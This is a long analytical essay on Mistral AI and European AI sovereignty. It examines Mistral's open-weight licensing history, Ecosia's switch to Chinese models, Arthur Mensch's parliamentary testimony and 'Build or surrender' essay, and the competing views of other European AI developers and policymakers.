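The last layer, the ability to train the next version, is the hardest for a customer to obtain. Open weights capture a model at one point in time, so they become outdated. A two-year-old model may still summarise letters well, but it is a poor defence against criminals who have a new one. Mensch himself argued in October, in "Build or surrender", that relying on other people's openness is still dependence.

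虎嗅网 compares Europe's position with its decision to build the Galileo satellite navigation system even though American GPS was free. The US military controlled GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Galileo was late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but Europe no longer has to accept whatever terms the US offers. On this view, Mistral could be worth its cost as a fallback even if it never led the field, because buyers with an alternative get better prices. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Mistral, because Galileo locates users about as accurately as GPS and its satellites last for years, while Mistral's models trail the leaders and need replacing every few months.

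### What would a hospital or a bank have gained?

Suppose a German hospital had started using Fable on 10 June to summarise patients' notes. Two days later it would have needed another model, and the obvious choice was Opus 4.8, from the same supplier and under the same contract. Axios described the best Chinese open-weight models of the time as rivals to Opus 4.8, so an open model might have done the job about equally well, but the hospital would have gained very little from using one over 18 days.

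A European hospital would have benefited greatly from having an open model on its own server if the US government had barred foreigners from every American model for a year. It could have kept using that model, while hospitals without one would all have had to find new suppliers at once and test the new models before trusting them with patients.

A university hospital could afford this insurance. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Renting four chips around the clock at $4 per chip-hour costs about $140,000 a year. The hospital would also need people to look after the system, and four chips can serve only a limited number of doctors at once. A village practice would have to rely on a hosting company and its prices and contracts.

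A bank may worry more about its provider retiring a model version than about US government orders. If the provider retires the version that the bank uses to assess loans, the bank has to repeat its tests on the provider's timetable. With open weights, the bank can decide when to switch. It could get something similar from a closed provider by negotiating a long notice period, but such a contract does not bind the US government.

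### Does Mistral meet its own standard?

Mistral has released models on very different terms since 2023. These are some of the main ones:

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Codestral | May 2024 | Public weights, but commercial use requires a contract |
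| Large 2 | July 2024 | Public weights, but commercial use requires a contract |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Open weights, but large companies need a contract |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Open weights, but companies that sell access need a contract |

For almost two years, from February 2024 to December 2025, businesses could not simply download Mistral's flagship and use it. Mistral was selling its best models much as OpenAI did. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Mensch spoke in March 2025 of a renewed focus on open source to compete with DeepSeek, but two months later the company released Medium 3 as a closed model. Businesses could freely use a Mistral flagship again only with Large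 3, when Chinese developers were already giving away very good models. Competition seems to have influenced Mistral's return to open flagships at least as much as principle did.

Even Large 3 was only partly open. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for an index that rates the openness of AI models, accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it published the weights but kept the training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page lists no information about the data used at either stage of training. A bank can run such a model for as long as it likes, but it cannot find out what data the model was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

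Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 without naming a licence. Franzen reported that the weights would come on 27 October, after developers, security experts and governments had tried the model. While customers were still waiting, Cornelißen remarked that Mistral was deciding what to release, when and on what terms. This was Mensch's own complaint, made from the user's point of view. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

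Under the licence, companies may run Large 4 on their own servers, change it and use it commercially. Only companies that offer other people access to the model need a separate contract, according to 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026). For a hospital with its own machines, this is nearly as good as Apache 2.0. The village practice is worse off than it would be with Large 3, which any hosting company may offer without Mistral's permission. If Mistral raised its prices for Large 4, rival hosts could undercut it only on terms Mistral had agreed to.

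Mistral's infrastructure is in Europe but consists largely of American hardware. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, on Nvidia chips. In June Lacroix expected 50 megawatts of the company's own computing capacity to be ready that summer, and in August Mistral announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, twenty times as much. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt is enough for about half a million chips. That would be a huge project for Europe, but Amodei expected a developer to need millions. Unless a European company produces a competitive chip in the meantime, Mistral will have to buy nearly all of its chips from American suppliers.

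To pay for this, Mistral is asking large companies to commit in advance to buying capacity for several years. The heads of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel-technology company Amadeus have endorsed the plan. Such a commitment protects customers from shortages when chips are scarce, but it also makes leaving more expensive, so by Cornelißen's test it is a new form of dependence.

The Decoder reported that American investors held about 30% of Mistral's shares in July 2026. This seems a smaller problem than Mistral's dependence on Nvidia chips. Minority shareholders cannot switch off a model, and the French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive industries. The US government could put far more pressure on Mistral through Nvidia than through its American investors.

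### The customer who left

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, had replaced Mistral with Chinese models and halved its costs. The story comes from a Politico interview with Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, which 杨 (2026) summarised in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*.

Most of this account is accurate. In May, Ecosia announced in *Our AI just got even better* that it now ran its AI almost entirely on a European provider because it wanted technology that was "not subject to political whims". Kroll told Politico that this meant replacing OpenAI with Mistral. About five months later, Ecosia moved to the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, through the European hosting company Melious. The halved costs are Kroll's own figure, and 송 (2026) rightly presents them as a claim in *에코시아, 5개월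 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*.

Kroll said that Mistral's models were a full year behind their competitors and that its servers were often overloaded. He based his judgement of quality on months of using Mistral's earlier models, since Large 4 had appeared in preview only two days before the story broke. Ecosia may also have been using small models. An Ecosia support page, stored in March, names Mistral Small 3.2 as the model behind its search summaries.

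Kroll's other reasons were that Mistral relied on international investors, so it was not truly sovereign, and that France gets much of its electricity from nuclear power. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, thought the nuclear objection took some nerve, given how Germany generates its own electricity. The objection to investors seems inconsistent with a move to models from Chinese companies, unless Kroll cares about who can interfere with the service. Moonshot's shareholders have no control over a copy of Kimi on a European server.

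Mensch could fairly call the episode a success for his advice, even though Mistral lost Ecosia as a customer. Ecosia changed its models twice in a year, kept its AI on European servers and didn't need any developer's permission.

Any developer that gives away its model's weights can be undercut by hosts that didn't pay to develop the model. Suppose, for illustration, that answering a thousand questions costs €1 in chips and electricity, whichever model is used. Mistral might have to charge €1.50 because it also has to pay its researchers and train its next model, while a host that downloads someone else's model for free can charge €1.10 and still make a profit. The problem is worse for a European developer if Chinese rivals give away better models.

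Mistral has responded in two conflicting ways. The licence for Large 4 stops hosting companies from selling the model without a contract, which protects Mistral's income but makes the model less open. And in August, two months before Ecosia left, Mistral announced that its platform would offer GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from the same family as one of those Ecosia chose. A customer can therefore switch to a Chinese model and still pay Mistral for hosting. Hosting other companies' models may be good business, but it does not give Europe the ability to train its own.

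Kroll sees the Chinese models as an opportunity for Europe, which can now use strong AI without spending billions on training it. This works as long as someone else pays for the training and publishes the models. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, says the top seven of the ten best open-weight models are Chinese and warns that Europe could quickly come to depend on them. If their makers stopped publishing, Ecosia could keep using the versions it has and its users might not notice for a year, but a bank that relied on the same models to find flaws in its software would probably notice much sooner.

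## Does Mistral still reject the race?

Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, told a newspaper in 2024 that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. In October 2026 he warned that Europe had to build frontier models or surrender, so Mistral may have joined the race it used to mock.

In an interview with Axios at Davos in January, Mensch said that the value in AI lies in adapting models to a customer's needs and controlling where they run, not in the model itself, according to Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026). On that view, a country without its own frontier model has fairly little to worry about as long as it can download someone else's, but by May Mensch was very worried.

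### The hearing in May

On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a French National Assembly committee investigating France's dependence on foreign technology. According to the official record, he told the deputies that the question was how Europe could compete in AI, because giving up would mean dropping out of world affairs altogether (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026).

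Much of Mensch's case rested on the claim that AI is becoming all of digital services. "Today, the cloud is artificial intelligence," he said, in the translation in French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French lawmakers*. He meant mainly that AI is where the profits are. Storage and hosting earn very little, while a company that runs AI models for its customers can keep about half its revenue after paying for chips and power. A European company could therefore start with AI and add the rest of the cloud later, but it would never grow large by starting with storage. If Europe supplied only the electricity, he said, 90% of the value would go elsewhere.

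He then estimated what importing AI would cost. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill on AI, and he expected all of Europe to do the same within three or four years, which would come to about €1 trillion a year. But Mistral is an AI company, so its spending may not be a good guide to the rest of the economy. Only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in 虎嗅网, and in Romania only 5% did.

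His larger figures are harder to defend. Later in the hearing he put Europe's potential AI spending at €8 trillion a year, assuming €10,000 each for 400 million people. The total would actually be €4 trillion, and 400 million is most of the EU's population, including children and pensioners. Three weeks later he told CNBC that all the wages in Europe came to about $9 trillion, so €8 trillion would mean spending roughly as much on AI as on wages. His €1 trillion estimate is more believable, but it is still about four times what he said Europe now pays the United States for digital services.

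Mensch's warning about electricity made headlines. France has an average surplus of about 9 gigawatts, and he expected American companies to take most of it within two years, because they could afford to build data centres before they had customers for them. Everyone else would then have to wait for new power stations. He argued that Europeans therefore had to invest hundreds of billions straight away, since "in two years, it will be too late". He put the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion over five years, so using up the French surplus would cost about $450 billion. American technology companies spend more than that on AI infrastructure in a single year, so they could at least afford to do it.

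Mensch was much calmer about the models themselves. When a deputy asked whether Anthropic's Mythos was as powerful as people said, he replied that every developer's models had been getting predictably better at finding software flaws over the same six months. He added that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws Mythos was said to have found. In one afternoon, he told the committee that nobody was pulling ahead in models but that a few companies were about to lock up the electricity needed to run them.

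Mensch also complained about a story Americans tell, in which Europe has lost because bureaucrats in Brussels regulate what they cannot invent. Europeans had absorbed this story, he said, and he called that "a form of colonialism". He has a point, because the belief can be self-fulfilling if it leads founders to move to California. But he had just given the committee some good evidence for the story when he described signing hundreds of documents and opening dozens of bank accounts to set up Mistral in about ten European countries. He ended the hearing by warning that France could become a "vassal state".

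On CNBC in June he blamed the short window on scarce chips and memory as well as electricity. He also described a "compounding effect", in which American suppliers reinvest Europe's money in American research and so make Europe still more dependent. He evidently no longer objects to the word "race", since he said Europe could not afford a trade deficit of a trillion if it wanted to stay "in the race".

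In the same interview, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic could "absolutely" become customers for Mistral's computing capacity. This is easier to reconcile with his fear that Americans will buy up Europe's electricity if his concern is who owns the data centres, because Mistral would still earn the revenue and could choose its next customer.

### AGI, the Pope and oil

In late May Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, went further than Mensch had, saying that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive "very soon" and that "it is very important that we have access to these models also in Europe". According to Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem*, he thought such models might lead to a cure for cancer, and that Europe could be shut out of it. Apart from the emphasis on Europe, these views resemble Dario Amodei's.

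Lample's words were about access, though Gizmodo took them to mean that Europe must achieve AGI itself. Building a model is one way to secure access to it, and a treaty, a long contract or a downloaded copy might also work, though less reliably. So Lample accepted that AGI is near without claiming that the first company to build it would win.

On Monday 25 May, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which criticised the use of AI in war and called for international rules to curb its development. Mensch rejected the criticism that Thursday. He said that he was all for peace, but that Europe's adversaries were using AI and, as long as they were a threat, "we do need to have our own capabilities" (Reuters, *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use*, 2026).

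Gizmodo compared this with the way American companies cite China as a reason not to slow down. The comparison is fair, since both arguments use a rival's behaviour to justify one's own. But deterrence does not require having the best weapons. An army can deter an attack with drones that would inflict unacceptable losses, even if the enemy's drones are slightly better. Mensch had argued roughly this to the deputies, using Russia's drones as his example.

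Jo Caudron rejects this whole way of thinking in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. He argues that no superpower could risk using AI superweapons, because doing so would bring down the world order. That may be true of superweapons, but his argument does little to reassure a country facing drones.

In mid-June, a few days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, Mensch published a post comparing AI to oil as a source of power. He had been moving toward this comparison for months. In January he told students that "our role is to transform megawatts into intelligence", according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), and in May he advised the deputies to think of data centres as mines.

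Oil is a good comparison for someone who expects several winners. Americans began drilling for it in Pennsylvania in 1859. Saudi Arabia struck oil almost eighty years later and has still done very well. But importers learned how much power the sellers had when Arab producers imposed an embargo in 1973.

The comparison with oil is weaker in other ways. Anyone can copy an open-weight model but not a barrel of oil, so an importer of AI can be much safer than an importer of oil. AI may well also help its owner build better AI, and that feedback loop, which oil lacks, is the main reason to expect a single winner.

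### "Build or surrender"

Mensch published his essay on LinkedIn on 15 October, while Brussels was debating whether Europe should stop trying to build frontier models. He called leaving them to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", and Constantin quotes his prediction of "economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations". "Unprecedented" may be too strong, given the history of Europe's former colonies. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

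He starts with the internet, where Europeans built applications and left the platforms to others. European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. 虎嗅网 points out that this is more than the EU's annual budget.

The pattern is real, and Europe's loss may be large, but it is probably a good deal smaller than the €260 billion its companies spent. In May Mensch told the deputies that customers generally buy a technology only if it costs them no more than half of the value it brings. By that rule, European companies got at least €520 billion of value for their money. The loss is the profit and research that a European supplier would have kept in Europe, minus the cost of creating that supplier.

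The history of the internet is also less discouraging than Mensch suggests. Google was a late search engine and Facebook a late social network, yet both still succeeded. But they had a huge, unified home market, which Mistral lacks.

His second premise is that each AI model, unlike the internet's basic protocols, has an owner who sets the terms for using it. Mensch mentions the suspension of Anthropic's models in June and, according to Cornelißen, stresses that the decision was made neither in Europe nor for European reasons. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, draws a similar lesson, arguing that the US government was in effect classifying such models as strategic assets.

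This premise has the best evidence, but it is in some tension with the first. Europe ran up its €260 billion bill even though the underlying protocols were open and nobody owned them, so openness did not protect it from dependence. A European model might not protect Europe either if American companies sold the best products built on it.

The third premise, as Mensch now writes, is that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." People who only download models have no say in which ones come out next, when, or under which licence. 虎嗅网 gives the example of OpenAI, which began as an open laboratory and later closed its models. The premise would have surprised some of Mistral's early admirers, because the company made its name by giving models away. Mensch had told the deputies that giving them away was a way to decentralise AI and displace established companies.

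He is right about future versions but less so about those that people have already downloaded. His argument also applies to Mistral's customers outside Europe. He told CNBC that Mistral was helping Singapore build AI that the country could still produce if Mistral disappeared. Singapore evidently thinks it can use French openness without depending too much on it, and Europe could try the same with Chinese openness.

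The last premise is that a state's security depends on being able to inspect and adapt the AI systems it uses and being sure of keeping access to them, because AI is moving into cyber defence and critical infrastructure. In May, Mensch told the deputies that letting Mythos scan the French army's code was out of the question.

If France needs the very best model to defend its networks, Mistral does not have it. If a somewhat weaker model will do, France can download a Chinese one that is better than Mistral's. The best reply is that nobody can yet examine a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, so an army has good reason to care who trained its model and on what data. That is a strong argument for using a European model in the army and in power stations, provided Mistral lets the state see the training data it keeps from everyone else. The argument has little bearing on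 ordinary business uses, such as a furniture company answering its emails.

Even if all four premises were sound, they would show only that Europe would be better off with its own frontier model, not that it can build one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI independently. Mistral plans to increase its capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more money to pay for it, but it is starting from a small base.

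### Which steps does Mistral accept?

The table compares the 2026 statements with the four steps of the winner-take-all account: (1) AGI is near, (2) the first to build it stays ahead, (3) the leader gets most of the value or power, and (4) being first outweighs other aims. If a row omits a step, the speaker took no position on it.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
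| January | Mensch at Davos | None | Step 2, because he sees China as level with the West; step 3, because he thinks the value lies in customising models |
| 12 May | Mensch at the National Assembly | Steps 2 and 3 in part, because a few companies can lock up power and customers and then raise prices | Step 2 for the models themselves, which he says improve everywhere at once |
| Late May | Lample on AGI | Step 1 | None |
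| 28 May | Mensch on the Pope | Step 4 in part, because he puts keeping up with adversaries before restraint | None |
| 2 June | Mensch on CNBC | Steps 2 and 3 in part, for whole regions rather than companies | Step 1 in part, because he plays down AGI as a concept |
| Mid-June | Mensch on oil | Step 3 in part, because he treats AI as a source of power | None |
| 15 October | Mensch in "Build or surrender" | Steps 2 and 3 in part, for whoever owns the models; step 4 in part, because he thinks Europe must build, though not necessarily first | None |

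Nobody at Mistral accepts every step of the argument, and nobody predicts in these statements that one company will win. The biggest change is on step 3. In January Mensch said the value lay outside the model, but in October he wrote that countries without their own models would lose their place in the world.

### Has Mensch changed his mind?

Most of this is consistent if Mensch believes that AI will have several winners, that only those who build it will be among them, and that few places are left. He told the deputies that he and his co-founders started Mistral in 2023 to counter an oligopoly they saw forming. An oligopoly has more than one winner, but it is still bad to be outside it.

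He does not object to all dependence. In May he said that people should think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation. On CNBC he was relaxed about Europe's reliance on foreign chips, because the chipmakers rely on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. But he thinks Europe would have nothing comparable to bargain with for AI services unless it built some of its own. ASML may give Europe less protection than he supposes, but his principle is coherent and he applied it both times.

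His account of where the money goes doesn't fit with what he said in January, when he placed the value in customising models. If that were right, European companies could customise Chinese models and keep most of the value. But on 20 October, five days after the essay, he said that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it built applications on foreign models. The owner of a closed model can always take the value back by raising the price, but this does not apply to models that anyone can download, which the essay also warns against relying on.

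Perhaps he changed his mind as the models improved and changed how his own staff worked. He told the deputies that people had been able to hand an agent a full day's work for only about six months, and that Mistral's engineers no longer wrote code themselves. He called the resulting mixture of lost jobs, scarce electricity and trade deficits "revolutionary". But he based his two-year deadline on shortages of electricity and chips, not on new model capabilities, and in June, according to a summary of the CNBC interview, he still called AGI a "poor point concept". Lample may have expected AGI all along, so his forecast is weak evidence of a change.

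A less flattering explanation is that Mensch tells each audience what will help Mistral. He talked to business customers about their data, and to deputies about the trade deficit and the need to concentrate public spending on AI. He answered the Pope on the day Mistral announced a new data centre and deals with Airbus and BMW. QOSHE's *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026), a reposted Forbes article, sums up his message in New Delhi as a call for the rest of the world to control its own AI, with his help. In October he was trying to use language that policymakers in Brussels would understand, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Politico report.

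The timing of the essay is also suspicious. Mensch published his doubts about other people's openness roughly a week after news that Ecosia had left Mistral for Chinese open models. But he had already raised the worry in May, when he warned the deputies that without a European alternative, France would import the biases of American and Chinese models.

Adapting to an audience does not by itself make a speaker insincere, so what Mensch said against his own interest is more informative. He told the deputies that using regulation to defend European companies against American ones does not work, although such rules might well help Mistral. He also volunteered that part of the return on Mistral's success will go to its American investors, an awkward admission to a committee on dependence. But Mistral does want some forms of protection. Its head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the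 same committee that a European preference in public purchasing would create opportunities for European companies.

Mensch still rejects the idea of a race with a single winner, but he now says there is a deadline. Self-interest probably explains a lot about what he emphasises and when. It explains less of his underlying view, because he has told deputies, television viewers and LinkedIn readers that he worries about depending on American suppliers.

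### Is the two-year window a first-mover claim?

Mensch still describes a race in the economists' sense. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways in which early companies stay ahead: they lead in technology, they buy up scarce assets, or their customers find it expensive to leave. Amodei's account of AI relies on technology that improves itself, while Mensch's relies mainly on scarce assets. It also relies partly on customers who cannot easily leave, since he told the deputies that companies can raise their prices once they have captured supply and demand.

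An advantage in scarce assets does not depend on AGI, and several companies can share it. It also tends to wear off. Mensch estimates that France will need 40 gigawatts for AI within about five years, more than four times its present surplus of 9. Someone will therefore have to build new power stations, whoever gets the surplus. A company that missed it could try again when those stations opened, though by then it might have lost many years and most of its customers.

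His argument also holds only if the leaders' advantage is neither too weak nor too strong. If leads vanish quickly, Europe can let others pay for the expensive experiments and join in later. If a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, Europe is already too late. *Sovereignty is not European chatbot*, an article published by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reaches the second conclusion, arguing that those who have the best models will develop better ones faster, so Europe cannot build a model that competes at the top.

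Mensch disagrees. In the foreword to a Mistral AI white paper, he calls AI a chance for Europe "to not only catch up but to lead", and in October he claimed to be only months behind. But the more easily Mistral can catch up in models, the more his case for a deadline depends on electricity and chips.

That deadline falls in May 2028, two years after the hearing. Mistral is aiming for 200 megawatts by 2027, about 2% of the French surplus. Mensch told the deputies that a company needs roughly 1 gigawatt, and that Mistral would get there only in 2028 or 2029. By the summer the company was talking about 2030. So Mistral expects to reach the necessary scale around the time Mensch says it will be too late, or a couple of years after that.

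Mensch could reply that what matters is reserving the land and power in time, and that the data centres can follow. Anyone will be able to check this in 2028 by looking at who holds the contracts for France's spare electricity. He will have been right if American companies hold most of them and European developers cannot get power at a reasonable price. If Mistral is still expanding and he is still saying Europe has two years, the two-year window was a way of conveying urgency.

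## Do other European developers agree?

Few European developers expect one company to win everything, but they disagree about whether Europe needs leading models of its own, and a few have set out to build AGI themselves. In September 2026, European leaders argued that Europe need not build frontier models. Mensch responded in October by warning that Europe must build them or surrender.

| Who | What the company makes | View |
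|---|---|---|
| Jarek Kutylowski, DeepL | Translation software that runs on its own models | Europe needs its own models |
| Jonas Andrulis, founder of Aleph Alpha | Software that helps governments and companies use AI | A European language model is not enough to support a business |
| Clément Delangue and Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face | A website and tools for sharing open models | Many specialised models will serve people better than one general model |
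| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Experimental models of the physical world | AGI is a confused idea, and the world needs many open models |
| Max Junestrand, Legora | Software for lawyers, built on American models | Europe should use frontier models and leave others to build them |
| David Silver, Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns by trial and error | Superintelligence is the goal |

All these views suit the companies' businesses. That would be true even if everyone were honest, because people decide what kind of company to start partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thought Europe could never match OpenAI would sensibly have founded a company that buys models rather than one that develops them.

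### Those who want European models

Kutylowski, DeepL's founder and chief executive, discussed European sovereignty in Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026) in September and sided with Mensch a month later. "We need our own models, and we need the whole value chain of AI," he told Politico, in an interview that Constantin quotes. He gave the example of software engineering, where part of the money companies used to spend on engineers' salaries now goes to AI models. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

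Kutylowski's argument is about trade. It doesn't depend on a view about AGI, and it applies equally to one American supplier or five. But it omits what the customer saves. If a company replaces €100,000 of engineers' work with €20,000 of AI, the €20,000 leaves Europe, while the company keeps €80,000 to invest or pass on in lower prices. Whether Europe loses overall depends on what the engineers do next and whether the supplier can later raise its price to €90,000.

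The argument also doesn't show that a European model has to be among the best in the world. DeepL has done well with translation models, and its customers don't mind that these lack other abilities, such as proving theorems. But general-purpose chatbots have also become good translators, which gives Kutylowski a reason to care who owns them.

Jonas Andrulis tried to build roughly what Kutylowski wants. He left Apple and founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, and journalists soon called it Europe's OpenAI. In September 2024 he told Bloomberg that just having a European language model was no longer a sufficient business model and did not justify the investment. He stepped down as chief executive the following year.

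The remark is evidence about the business, not about whether AGI is possible. It deserves some weight because Andrulis was abandoning a plan he had spent five years on. But he also had a reason to blame the market, since that sounds better than admitting that his models had fallen behind. Mistral's revenue then grew about twentyfold in a year on a fairly similar promise to European customers, so either Andrulis was too pessimistic or Europe could support only one such company.

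Hugging Face is based in New York, so it is hard to count as European, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia all invested in it in 2023. At an Axios event in November 2025, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued directly against a single winner. He said that too much attention and money had gone into the idea that one model with enormous compute would solve every problem for everyone, when a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, doesn't need to explain the meaning of life.

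Delangue expected many smaller, specialised models, which would give Hugging Face more to host. The evidence so far is mixed. Bridgewater's financial experiment with an open Chinese model supports his prediction. But in 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced a model trained partly on its own huge archive. Within months, researchers found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several of the same tests. Delangue also said that the bubble in large language models might burst in 2026. It had not burst by that autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion.

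His co-founder Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, doubted Amodei's prediction that AI would compress many decades of biology into a few years. In a March 2025 essay, "The Einstein AI Model", he argued that the laboratories were producing AI that answers questions well, like an excellent student, but that great scientists ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens this objection. An AI answered a question that excellent human students had failed to answer for 167 years, but a person had posed the question. If AI systems remain much worse at choosing questions than at answering them, people will still have to direct AI research, and the feedback loop that Anthropic describes will run more slowly.

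Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company working on "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations develop. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and people don't notice the problems they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis seems right about the word "general", since a brain can be able to learn almost anything without being good at everything.

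LeCun has a better objection to the idea of a race. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he expected human-level AI to come through gradual progress, not in a single event where somebody discovers a secret and switches on a machine. He also said people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that the world needs a variety of them, built on open models, for the same reason a democracy needs a varied press.

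That last argument doesn't depend on how close the race is. If one company pulled far ahead, its control over what people read would be even more worrying. LeCun's doubts about language models help his company, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to try a different approach. But he held the same doubts at Meta while it was spending heavily on language models.

### Those who would rather use models than build them

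Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the other camp's best-known statement in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, when she said Europeans need not develop the frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major shift from 2025, when European AI was supposed to be "essential to Europe's future independence".

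For her claim to hold, Europe would have to use AI better than the United States does. American companies use AI too, so if Europe used it only as well as they do, the United States would get the same benefits plus the developers' profits. According to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026), von der Leyen told French employers in August that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors. A similar pace would not be enough for Europe to draw the greatest value from AI.

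Some historical evidence supports her view. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen by spreading a new technology through their whole economy more than by dominating its invention. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could put machine tools to use. Relying on Germany's chemical industry was risky, however. The United States bought most of its dyes there, and when the war cut off supplies, American textile mills ran short and the country had to build a dye industry in a hurry.

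Six days after the speech, Max Junestrand of Legora told Politico that Europe should put no effort into a frontier laboratory, calling the idea wishful thinking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*, reports that Legora runs entirely on models from American laboratories. Junestrand sees a model as an input, like flour for a baker, and thinks most of the value comes from what people make with it.

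Junestrand and von der Leyen reached the same conclusion, although he thought that warnings about rogue AI were largely marketing and she took them at face value. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, notes that she borrowed Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" and offered to bring the main laboratories together to discuss it. She reasoned that if the people developing the technology think it is time to slow down, Europe should think so too. Mensch agrees with Junestrand about the marketing but disagrees with both of them about building European models, so people's opinions on safety warnings are a poor guide to whether they want such models.

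Junestrand's view suits Legora, because public money that Europe doesn't spend on a laboratory could go to application developers. But a European laboratory could also help Legora as a potential supplier, since buyers usually gain from having more suppliers to choose from.

He also conceded to Politico that getting new models later than American companies was of course a competitive disadvantage, which weakens his case. Stanciuc reports that over the previous year, OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly given American companies their latest models before European ones. Legora competes with Harvey, an American company that sells similar software to the same large law firms. If Harvey could offer a much better model two months earlier, some of those firms might sign long contracts before Legora caught up.

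Junestrand was no more sympathetic to sovereignty at a conference in Turin on 8 October. In *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling sovereignty at the software layer "kind of an excuse for companies who are not bold enough to compete globally". His customers have offices in Europe, America and Asia, so a specifically European product makes no sense to them. He accepted that sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure.

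Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who interviewed him on stage, put more weight on that exception. She is president and managing director of General Catalyst, an American investment firm that has backed both Legora and Mistral. She pointed out that 70% of Europe's GDP comes from services, where AI has begun to take over some tasks. She argued that the value will leave Europe unless the continent has its own energy and computing clusters.

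Two weeks later Legora raised $550 million at a valuation of $8.8 billion, as Tech.eu's *Legora’s valuation leaps to $8.8BN as raises $550M* (2026) reports. Legora trains no frontier model, yet its valuation is roughly a third of Mistral's. Its investors evidently don't expect the model makers to take all the profits, although the profits they are betting on may never arrive.

### Who keeps the money?

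Junestrand and von der Leyen deny the third step of the winner-take-all account. They can accept that American companies will stay ahead for good, as long as those companies compete hard enough to keep their models reasonably priced.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who helped start the EuroStack campaign for European digital infrastructure, thinks this misunderstands bargaining. Caffarra (2026) writes in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that "rents flow to the party with the larger bargaining power". Rents are income beyond what a supplier needs to stay in business, and bargaining power comes from having alternatives to a deal.

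Suppose a law firm pays Legora €100, of which €20 goes to a model developer and €50 to Legora's staff and other costs. Legora keeps €30. If three developers offer equally good models, none of them can charge much more than €20, because Legora would switch to another. If lawyers will accept only one developer's model, that developer can charge nearly €50 before Legora has no profit left and gives up.

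Caffarra cites smartphones as evidence. European companies built apps assuming that app store owners would treat them fairly, because a shop needs goods to sell. But there were two app stores and some two million apps, so Apple could charge large developers 30% on digital sales for years.

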